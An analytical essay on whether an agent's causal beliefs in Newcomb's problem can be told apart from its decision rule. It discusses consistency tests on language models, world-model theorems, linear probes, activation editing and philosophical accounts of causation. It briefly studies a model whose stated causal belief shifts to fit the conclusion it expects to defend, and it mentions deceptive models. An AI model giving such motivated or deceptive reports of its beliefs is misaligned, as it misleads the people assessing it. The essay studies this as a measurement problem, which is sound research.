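Separate conversations make it harder for a model to fit one answer to another. Cooper and colleagues use them in the ACCoRD benchmark, where they ask one instance of a model for the probability of a claim and another instance for the probability that both that claim and a second one are true. To be consistent, the probability of both claims can't be higher than the probability of the first alone. Even the best models are well short of fully consistent on such tests. An experimenter who gets inconsistent probabilities for the boxes from separate conversations shouldn't put much weight on either number.

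A more direct test uses the hint from Chen and Benton's experiment. The experimenter asks the interventional question about the same set-up in three separate conversations. One begins with a remark that experts favour one box, one with a remark that they favour two, and one with no remark. Expert opinion about the right choice is no evidence of whether a coin toss that moves someone's hand can change what is in a closed box, so the remarks should not change the answers. If a model answers 0.5 and 0.5 every time, the remarks, at least, have not affected its stated belief. If it answers 0.9 and 0.1 after the remark about one-boxing and 0.5 and 0.5 after the remark about two-boxing, its stated causal belief depends on the conclusion it expects to defend, and can't serve as independent evidence of the rule behind its choice.

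## Probes of internal world models

A model whose stated beliefs shift with the conclusion it expects to defend may still have a stable belief about how its choice relates to the prediction. An experimenter could look for that belief in its world model, the internal representation it uses to work out the consequences of actions and events. Theorems give some reason to expect capable agents to have world models, but they don't quite cover the player in Newcomb's problem.

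### Agents that adapt to new environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows what has changed but can't experiment on the patients. They use this example to explain why an agent that keeps deciding well after many such changes must have learned how treatments, diseases and symptoms cause one another.

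Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The decision may affect the agent's utility directly, but not through other variables in the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The agent then faces a large set of shifts, each of which sets or transforms variables in the environment, perhaps only with some probability, but leaves the decision alone. If the agent chooses optimally under all the shifts, its choices determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its utility, together with their probabilities. This holds for almost all such decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as problems in which a variable changes the spread of a payoff but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, its choices determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose worst-case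 error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent can bet at even odds that a stranger's opaque box is full, in a game where 68 per cent of players find it full. The experimenter announces that with probability q somebody has emptied the box since the prediction. The agent should bet as long as (1 − q) × 0.68 exceeds 0.5, so it stops at q = 0.265, from which the experimenter can calculate the 0.68. The experimenter then adds that a device the predictor did not foresee made the stranger take one box. An agent that thinks the act doesn't affect the box still stops at 0.265, while one that thinks the act fills the box replaces 0.68 with 0.95 and keeps betting until q reaches about 0.47.

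This bet fits the theorem because it doesn't affect the box and nobody predicted it. The player's choice of boxes doesn't fit, because Richens and Everitt assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts, whereas a reliable predictor fills the box more often for agents whose policy is to one-box. And if the act did influence the prediction, as Bob believes, the decision would affect the agent's utility through the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that their theorem could be extended to such "mediated" decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper entitled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which may already provide this extension.

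Allowing mediated decisions would not help identify Cara's causal beliefs. Richens and Everitt calculate expected utility as the causal rule does, and under that rule she prefers two boxes in every shifted environment, whether she has an excellent causal model or none. There is therefore no switching point from which to infer her beliefs.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and leave its environment alone. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and eventually reach. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent achieves each one at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy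 would. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P that satisfies:

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to 101 steps long, the estimate of a true probability of 0.95 is off by at most 0.033.

The experimenter extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which half it pursues. Suppose a robot must commit to "at most r" or "more than r" before pulling a lever 100 times, and succeeds if the number of times the lever opens a door matches its commitment. As r rises past the number of openings it should expect, a competent robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r", and the switching point reveals how reliable the lever is. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents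 in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Newcomb's problem violates the assumptions in three ways. The agent can't see inside the opaque box, the predictor responds to the agent's policy as well as its current action, and a single choice of boxes with an immediate payoff is a myopic task. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all immediate goals while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities.

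Even a recovered model would be ambiguous. It gives the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. In an ordinary environment, this probability is both conditional and interventional, because the action is connected to the next state only through its effects. With a predictor, the two differ, so a recovered value of 0.95 for a full box after one-boxing could be either the conditional or the interventional probability. Richens and colleagues similarly note that when two variables change at the same time, the model generally doesn't show which causes the other.

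Both theorems guarantee that a capable agent's model is close to the truth, but an observer of Newcomb choices also wants to detect false beliefs like Bob's. The 2025 method can do this in principle, because it recovers the agent's model, true or false, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

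### What behaviour leaves open

Most observers can't present an agent with every possible shift or goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer from watching an agent in one environment. They assume the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under an intervention on the policy. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in that environment.

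An agent's behaviour can still fail to reveal important beliefs. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They construct two causal models that agree on everything an observer could record but differ on what would happen if a second drug fixed patients' blood pressure at one level. In one model, treatment 1 would succeed for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the AI's record which treatment it would prefer for these patients.

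In some cases the record of an agent's behaviour rules out an action, and watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. If the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, the record rules out nothing. Behaviour also can't settle what an agent believes about certain counterfactuals. Bellot and colleagues consider how much better or worse an agent thinks a person would have fared as a member of another group, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The answers consistent with the agent's behaviour always span a range of width 1 that includes zero.

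In Newcomb's problem, the assumptions behind these results already settle what the observer is trying to learn. The formula for choice fixes the decision rule, and grounding excludes an agent that is wrong about the effects of its choice. Without these assumptions, an observer can infer even less.

### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Researchers can examine a language model's internals as well as its behaviour. As the model processes a text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple model trained to read a specified variable from these activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers, which might be high when the predictor expects one-boxing and low when it expects two-boxing.

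In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think it is better to look for a language model's beliefs in its internal representations than in its bets, since a model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. They propose four standards for belief representations, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | What it would require of a probe for the box's contents |
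|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | It reads "full" when the story says that a witness saw the money go in |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | Its conditional and overall readings fit together as stated probabilities should, however the story is worded |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | It also works for envelopes, safes and hospital records |
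| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Editing it changes the model's forecasts to match |

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a published probe that had scored over 80 per cent at telling true sentences from false ones. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on negated sentences, so it had been detecting something other than truth. Accuracy can also be tested only on questions with settled answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave "humans have free will" out of a test set, and whether a choice can influence a prediction may be no easier to settle. An experimenter would therefore have to train the probe on stories that state the answer and then apply it to stories that do not.

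Coherence is also too weak a test by itself, because many things besides a model's beliefs are coherent. A probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would pass, and so might one that tracked what a typical LessWrong user believes about predictors. Uniformity would help by showing that the probe works beyond the stories used to train it, but there is some evidence against uniformity in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities.

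### Building the study

No study found so far has probed a language model's causal beliefs in a Newcomb-like task. The nearest is *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which includes prompts for "one-box-tendency". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The one-boxing prompts tell the model to trust predictive systems and care about long-term outcomes, while the two-boxing prompts tell it to prefer immediate, certain rewards and be sceptical of prediction. A vector built from this contrast would therefore mix the choice with patience and trust in the predictor, and would contain nothing specific about causation.

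A study of causal beliefs needs stories that vary the predictor's reliability separately from whether the choice affects what is in the box. In some stories, the predictor closes the box before the player chooses. In others, a clerk watches the choice, fills or empties the box to match, and sometimes makes a mistake.

| Story | Reliability | Gap between conditional probabilities | Gap between interventional probabilities |
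|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor closes the box first | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Predictor closes the box first | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clerk watches the choice | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clerk watches the choice | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A probe cannot show which of two quantities a model represents if the two are always equal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a case of this problem. Language models read sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are processes that produce symbols according to an unobserved state. Linear probes then tested whether the language models' activations encoded the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The probes recovered more of this information than the controls could account for, roughly to the extent that theory predicted. But in a process called Mess3, the probabilities of the hidden states and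 of the next symbol are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could show which of them the network represented.

The experimenter then trains separate probes for the predicted act, the player's own act and the contents of the box. In ordinary Newcomb stories these nearly always agree, so with a 95 per cent reliable predictor, a probe for the prediction could be right 95 per cent of the time by detecting the act instead. The training set should therefore contain all eight combinations in equal numbers, including stories where the predictor is wrong or a thief empties the box. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly trained separate linear probes for beliefs from two perspectives in a model that handles images and text. The four combinations of those beliefs formed distinct clusters in the activations.

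A fourth probe, trained to tell the clerk stories from the others, would test whether the model represents the act as influencing the contents. But the probe might detect the wording of the story rather than the model's view of it. Probes in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used only the initial vectors for the names in a question about conflicting beliefs, before the model had combined them with any context. They predicted the outcome of the conflict at least as well as the models themselves did. The experimenter should train the same kind of baseline here. If the initial vector for the word "clerk" is enough to identify the influence stories, a high score would not be evidence of causal beliefs. The test stories should therefore separate the word from the influence, for example by having a camera relay the choice to a machine that fills the box, or by including a clerk who only sweeps the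 floor.

The experimenter can then apply the fourth probe to stories like the original problem, which give the predictor's record but don't explain it. The probe's reading estimates what the model assumes about influence, but this could still be an assumption that the model attributes to the story's narrator or to people who write about Newcomb's problem. The reading alone also doesn't show that the assumption affects anything. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) calls a linear readout of this kind in games an "internal belief" and explicitly leaves open whether the model uses it to decide.

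### Changing the act inside the network

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing that representation and seeing whether the model's output changes. Richens and Everitt describe an early example, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the edited position.

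More recent evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. For each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to say that word, then or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one direction in the activations per word, which they used to detect words that the model was using but had not written. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

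The model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly active, so the reading did not just reflect the words in the prompt. Swapping which strategy was active reversed the model's choice.

Other results show that information can be present and readable during a task without contributing to it, so probes should be interpreted with caution. In one experiment, the model's representation of "Spanish" was active whenever it dealt with a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed which famous author the model named, from García Márquez to Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also used another method to build probes for the unspoken intermediate steps, and split each probe into a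 part made of word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping them changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. A probe can therefore be accurate even though most of what it reads has relatively little effect on the answer.

In the Newcomb study, the experimenter would edit the activations until the act probe's reading changed from "one box" to "two boxes", then check whether the prediction probe's reading changed to match. The prediction probe should take its reading several layers after the edit, because the two probes may rely partly on the same activations. If their directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations ten units in the act probe's direction moves the prediction reading by three units before the network has done any further computation. Gurnee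 and colleagues checked for a similar overlap, in case the representation of the intermediate step, "spider", already contained some of the answer, "8". Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the answer from the intermediate step.

If the probe's reading of the prediction changes when the experimenter edits the act inside the network, the cause could be a belief like Bob's that the act influences the prediction. It could also be the ordinary inference from act to prediction that Ann and Cara also make, since the network may process the edited act as evidence about the prediction even though the experimenter set it. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can repeat the edit in stories where a device that the predictor did not foresee determines the act.

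| Agent | Prediction follows the edit when the player chooses | Prediction follows the edit when a device sets the act |
|---|---|---|
| Ann or Cara | Yes | No |
| Bob | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | No | No |

A model that overlooks the device would be mistaken for Bob, as in the written version of the question. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the edit may have missed the relevant part of the representation. Richens and colleagues raise the more basic worry that such experiments risk circularity. Expecting an agent to respond consistently when researchers edit its picture of the world comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, which is what the consistency is meant to prove.

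An experimenter could tell Ann from Bob, without relying on what they say, by editing the influence reading and watching what each chooses. If the edit removes the belief that the act fills the box, Bob should switch to two boxes, while Ann should keep taking one. The experimenter would need to check that the edit doesn't change the conditional probabilities, since that could make Ann switch too.

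This test also exposes a difficulty in applying the standard of use. Ann has a view about influence, but her choice of boxes doesn't depend on it, so her representation would fail the standard if that choice were the only evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model's output depends on more than its beliefs, and that an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently. The choice of boxes therefore can't show whether a model uses its causal beliefs unless the experimenter already knows its decision rule. Forecasts about strangers whose actions were forced by a device are a better test, because an accurate forecaster needs a view about influence whichever rule it follows. If editing that view changes the forecasts but the model itself still takes one box, it may be following the evidential rule or functional decision theory, or it may take one box whenever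 it recognises the puzzle.

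## Whether causal beliefs can be separated from the decision rule

The tests so far assume that Ann believes her choice has no influence on the box, and that she takes one box because she follows the evidential rule. Some philosophers would object that nobody can do both. Suppose that believing one thing causes another partly consists in treating the first as a way to get the second. Then Ann, who treats one-boxing as a way to get the million, believes that her choice influences the box, whatever she says about coins and devices. There would be no separate belief for questions, bets and probes to reveal.

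### Price's argument from chance

The philosopher Huw Price defends a view of this kind in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). He starts from David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that something counts as chance only if knowing it should constrain how confident a person is in an outcome. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally be 50 per cent confident of heads.

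The next premise is that unusual evidence can override the chances. In the example, God offers someone a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for correctly betting on heads and $50 for correctly betting on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 on average and betting on tails $25. Then Satan, who has a reliable crystal ball, reveals that the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the times this person bets. Betting on heads is now worth $1 on average and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis thought that a person's confidence should follow such evidence instead of the chances, which means betting on tails.

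Price then observes that people can describe this case in two ways without changing the bet. They can follow Lewis and say the chance of tails is still 50 per cent but the bettor should ignore it. Or they can follow the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what the evidence supports, and say the chance of tails is 99 per cent.

To get from chance to causation, Price changes the story so that a coin toss at midnight, after the choice, determines what is in the opaque box. The box will contain the million if the coin lands tails. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of one-boxers and heads for 99 per cent of two-boxers, so the payoffs and conditional probabilities are those of Newcomb's problem. On Hall's description, one-boxing raises the chance of tails. Causing something ordinarily involves raising its chance, so one-boxing seems to cause tails.

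Price generalises this into a definition. B causally depends on A if and only if an expert agent who used the evidential formula to calculate the expected payoff of bringing about A would use a value of P(B | A) that differs from P(B). On this definition, causal decision theory is evidential decision theory plus the principle that causal beliefs should guide one's conditional probabilities. If one-boxing is evidence of a full box from the player's own point of view, then it causes the box to be full, and Ann and Bob have the same belief.

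The step from chance to causation is open to challenge. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads. But a two-boxer can say that a one-boxer with a million dollars would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and no one can make a similar complaint about the winning coin bet. Price recognises this difference but rejects the complaint, because on his definition the one-boxer would have had only $1,000. He then challenges two-boxers to explain why causation in their sense should guide choice. They may have no good answer, but that would show only that they shouldn't act on their causal beliefs, which an observer could still measure.

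Price also concedes that the concept of causation is tied to more than deliberation. Michael Dummett, for instance, thought that a remote cause must begin a process leading to its effect. Someone who keeps such ties can say that one-boxing doesn't cause the box to be full, and that Newcomb's problem is an exception in which people should not follow the causal rule. Price thinks it is largely a matter of taste whether to describe the problem this way. If Ann does, she can deny that her choice influences what is in the box and still take one box.

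### Random assignment

Price's definition also affects how people should answer questions about forced acts. Suppose a random process assigns players to take one box or both. If the predictor is a seer who knows even the results of random processes, the one-boxers still get rich. A more realistic predictor who relies on people's habits would fail to predict the assignments. Price thinks one-boxing causes a full box only if the correlation persists under random assignment, and he recommends two-boxing if it does not. For the same reason, he recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

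He argues that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle find out before she decides, because once she found it out, she could choose to break the correlation. Her conditional probabilities for her own act should therefore match those she would have if the act were random.

By this standard, Ann makes a mistake about evidence when she answers 0.95 and 0.05 to the conditional questions but 0.5 and 0.5 to the questions about the device. Bob doesn't make this mistake, so even on Price's view an interviewer can tell them apart by their answers, as long as the predictor can fail to foresee the device.

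The difficulty is greater when the predictor is a seer, who foresees the outcome of any randomizing device. Even Cara then expects players whom a coin assigns to one-boxing to find the million. Her forecasts match Bob's, and they disagree only about what those players would have found if they had taken both boxes, which no observation could settle.

### What causal beliefs do besides guide choice

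Price's argument builds on an agency theory of causation that he and Peter Menzies published in 1993. *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014) defends a revised version against James Woodward. Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. On a familiar account, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. They held that the concept of causation is similarly tied to human agency, and that people acquire it from the experience of achieving one thing by doing another. Price now prefers to present the theory as an explanation of why creatures who act come to think in causal terms, and leaves aside what causation itself is.

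This theory doesn't by itself imply that Ann believes in influence. It ties causal concepts to being an agent, and Ann and Cara are both agents, so they could acquire the same concept in the same way and then use it differently when they choose. The objection to measuring causal beliefs depends on the stronger claim in Price's 2011 definition, that causal beliefs are guides to the probabilities used in deliberation.

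One reply to that claim is that people have causal beliefs about events they could never bring about. Ann and Cara can agree that moving continental plates cause earthquakes, though neither will ever have to decide whether to move one. Menzies and Price thought that people extend causal ideas to such events because they resemble events that people can manipulate. Woodward objected that the events have to resemble each other in their causes, because small models can mislead when processes that hardly matter in the model become important at full size. Price answers that Woodward also needs a principle for extending causal ideas to remote cases, and that the agency theory can use the same one. Whoever is right, beliefs about earthquakes have content that no decision rule supplies. But Ann and Cara's agreement about earthquakes doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "influence" when they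 face the boxes.

Causal beliefs also guide explanation, which is more closely tied to the agent's own act. If asked why their boxes were full, Ann would say that the predictor could tell what kind of person she was, and Bob would say that it was because he took only that box. But Price takes cases like one of Woodward's to show that people's causal judgements depend partly on what they treat as open to choice. In Woodward's example, a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, and nobody holds a stranger in a distant city responsible, although the stranger could have brought some. A player who has just been deliberating may therefore cite her choice as the cause, while a bystander would cite her character.

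Causal beliefs also guide forecasts about other people. Woodward distinguishes an agent that understands only the effects of its own actions, an agent that realises the same relation holds when others act, and an agent that also recognises the relation in nature when nobody acts. We can't infer what the first agent believes about the effects of its own actions from its forecasts about other people.

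Experiments go furthest in separating causal beliefs from the decision rule, as another of Woodward's examples shows. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and some recover because they expect to. Suppose that 60 per cent of those who knowingly take it get better, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. Both decision rules recommend giving the drug if the goal is recovery. If the experimenter nevertheless believes that the drug itself does nothing, she will forecast a 30 per cent recovery rate for patients who unknowingly swallow it in their food. Her forecast reveals a causal belief about her own freely chosen act that her choice does not reveal.

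The same method works for Newcomb's boxes. A player can choose to decide by tossing a coin, which Price counts as a special case of deliberation. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, she can say what she expects to find after an act that she performs willingly but that isn't evidence of her character.

### Spohn's early decision

In the placebo case, the decision to give the drug affects recovery by a route other than the drug itself. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) gives Newcomb's problem a similar structure. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but concludes there that even followers of the causal rule should take one box.

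An ordinary decision graph contains the act and the events that matter to the agent. Spohn adds the agent's decision situation, the beliefs and desires that lead to a decision, and calls the resulting graph reflexive. In a graph of this kind that Ellery Eells drew in 1982, some earlier factor causes both the decision situation and the prediction. Eells's argument about "tickles" then applies, so an agent who knows her own decision situation takes both boxes. Spohn instead draws an arrow from the decision situation to the prediction, so deciding on one box makes a prediction of one-boxing more likely by ordinary forward causation.

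If we leave the decision situation out of the graph again, the choice and the prediction are still correlated, because they share a cause. Spohn represents this correlation with a "shadow arrow" from the choice to the prediction, which he denies stands for backward causation. An observer who saw only this smaller graph would mistake the agent who holds it for Bob.

Spohn illustrates the change with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he recommends that someone with the desire smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking, he thinks a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. The rule is the same in both stories, but the agent's beliefs about what the desire causes differ.

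In Newcomb's problem, the disputed belief is about when the player commits to a choice. Cara thinks she is deciding only now, after the predictor has studied her. Spohn needs the player to have been committed to one-boxing all along and to discover this by deliberating. He compares this to believing there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

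Spohn says that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An experimenter could test this by presenting a new and persuasive argument for two-boxing after the predictor has closed the box. A player who had already decided to take one box should still do so. If she switches, she had not decided in Spohn's sense when the predictor studied her.

### A causal rule that learns arrows

In Stuart Armstrong's ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", the agent revises its causal graph from experience. Like an ordinary causal agent, it removes the arrows leading into its decision. It then considers possible arrows from the decision to every other variable, finds the graph that best fits its experience, and chooses by the causal rule. After playing Newcomb's game a few times and trying both choices, it adopts a graph with an arrow from its choice to the prediction, and takes one box. ACDT does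 not specify whether such an arrow represents influence on the past or just the presence of a good predictor.

An observer could say that the agent follows Bob's rule and has learned Bob's belief, or that it follows something like Ann's rule in causal notation. Forcing the agent's act would help to decide between these descriptions. Suppose the agent has found money in 95 of 100 rounds in which it took one box and in 5 of 100 in which it took both. An unforeseen device now makes it take one box. According to the agent's graph, setting the act changes the prediction, so the agent should forecast a full box with probability 0.95, whereas Ann, with the same experience, would forecast 0.5.

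If the box is then full in only half of the forced rounds, the agent has reason to look for a graph that distinguishes forced choices from free ones. The learned arrow works like a belief because it can lead to a wrong forecast and new evidence can correct it. The arrow also depends on how the agent experiments. If the agent had chosen by tossing coins that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would have found money equally often after either choice and would have had no reason to add the arrow.

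ACDT also differs from the evidential rule in some choices. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. An ACDT agent that meets such cases often enough should learn that paying has no effect on termites, and refuse.

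### Dependence through a shared procedure

Fay, who follows functional decision theory, relies partly on an ordinary belief that the predictor ran her procedure or an equivalent one. Inspecting the predictor's code could show that this belief is false. She can also use the belief to predict, for instance, that the predictor's simulation will make the same arithmetic mistakes she does.

The rest of Fay's reasoning concerns how to evaluate a choice. Cara can agree that the predictor ran the same procedure, and make all the same forecasts, but she holds yesterday's run fixed, whereas Fay varies it. No experiment can settle who is right, because a deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", asking what would follow from "two boxes" is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13, and the question can't be answered with ordinary probability theory.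 Before the procedure has finished, Fay may be unsure of its output and can then assign a high conditional probability to the simulation matching it, but Cara can assign the same probability.

An agent's belief that the predictor ran the same procedure as the agent is therefore a belief about the world. The instruction to vary that procedure's output everywhere it runs when comparing options is part of the decision rule. One could call this instruction a belief about logical causes, but that would add no prediction about what will happen.

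### Two ways of supposing an act

James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) provides a way to state these redescriptions exactly. An agent evaluates an act A by supposing that she performs it:

V(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, u is utility, and P(S ‖ A) is the probability of S on the supposition that A. Evidential theorists use indicative supposition. They provisionally accept that the act occurs and keep its evidential relations to everything else, so P(S ‖ A) equals P(S | A). Causal theorists use subjunctive supposition and ask how things would be if the agent performed the act.

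Joyce's representation theorem covers both causal and evidential decision theory. Halpern and Piermont start from preferences alone, but Joyce also uses the agent's judgements of which states are more likely under each supposition. If the preferences and judgements together satisfy his axioms, an expected utility formula represents them. To apply the theorem, an observer therefore needs to know something about the agent's beliefs as well as her choices.

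The choice depends only on the utilities and the values of P(S ‖ A). Ann could have reached her probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 by indicative supposition, without believing that her choice affects what is in the box, or by subjunctive supposition, believing that it does. An evidential agent who thinks that the predictor fills 68 per cent of boxes at random could also have Cara's 0.68 for both acts.

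For a single choice, an observer can always describe an evidential agent as a causal agent with different beliefs, whatever the probabilities are. The observer draws an arrow from the act to the state and sets each interventional probability equal to P(S ‖ A).

The two kinds of supposition can give different results when the agent is certain of something. Indicative supposition never requires her to give up a certainty, but subjunctive supposition sometimes does. Ann therefore takes both boxes whenever she can see what they contain. Bob might still take only the opaque box, even if he has seen a photograph of its inside, taken after the predictor closed it, and is certain that it is empty. He could reason that if he took only that box, it would have contained money all along and the photograph would have shown it. Bob's position may be unstable, though. Price questions whether someone who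 can see the contents, and still believes the usual story about the predictor, can regard herself as having a choice.

### Which differences survive

An observer who redescribes Ann as a causal agent must also attribute Bob's belief to her in every other context. Ann should then expect that if an unforeseen device makes a stranger take one box, that box will be full, and she should bet accordingly. If she doesn't, the redescription is wrong. The table applies this test to the cases above.

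| Choice | One description | Another description | What would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Evidential; denies influence | Causal; believes the choice fills the box | Forecasts after forced acts |
| Two boxes | Causal; denies influence | Evidential; thinks the predictor guesses | Forecasts about strangers who chose freely |
| One box | Causal; decided before the prediction | Evidential; decides in front of the boxes | Whether a new argument can still change the choice |
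| One box | Causal; has learned an arrow from choice to prediction | Evidential; accepts no such arrow | Forecasts after forced acts, until experience corrects them |
| One box | Believes that her procedure's output logically causes the prediction | Has a rule of varying that output everywhere | Nothing, if the descriptions agree about what the predictor ran |
| One box, against a seer | Causal; one-boxing causes a full box | Evidential; one-boxing is only evidence of a full box | Nothing that anyone could check |

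The first four rows describe real differences in belief. The last two only describe the same agent in different ways, and an observer can use whichever description is more convenient.

An observer can try to save a failed redescription by narrowing the belief. The observer might say Ann thinks that only free choices influence the predictor, so her answers about the device are irrelevant. The observer can then ask what she expects if she freely decides to follow a coin toss that the predictor cannot foresee. If she still expects no influence, the observer might say that only choices made for reasons count, which would need another test. Eventually the supposed belief may cover only this player choosing between these boxes in her usual way. The observer can then use it to predict only that she will take one box, which already follows from the evidential rule. Even Price would not count it as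 a causal belief, because he requires the correlation to survive random assignment.
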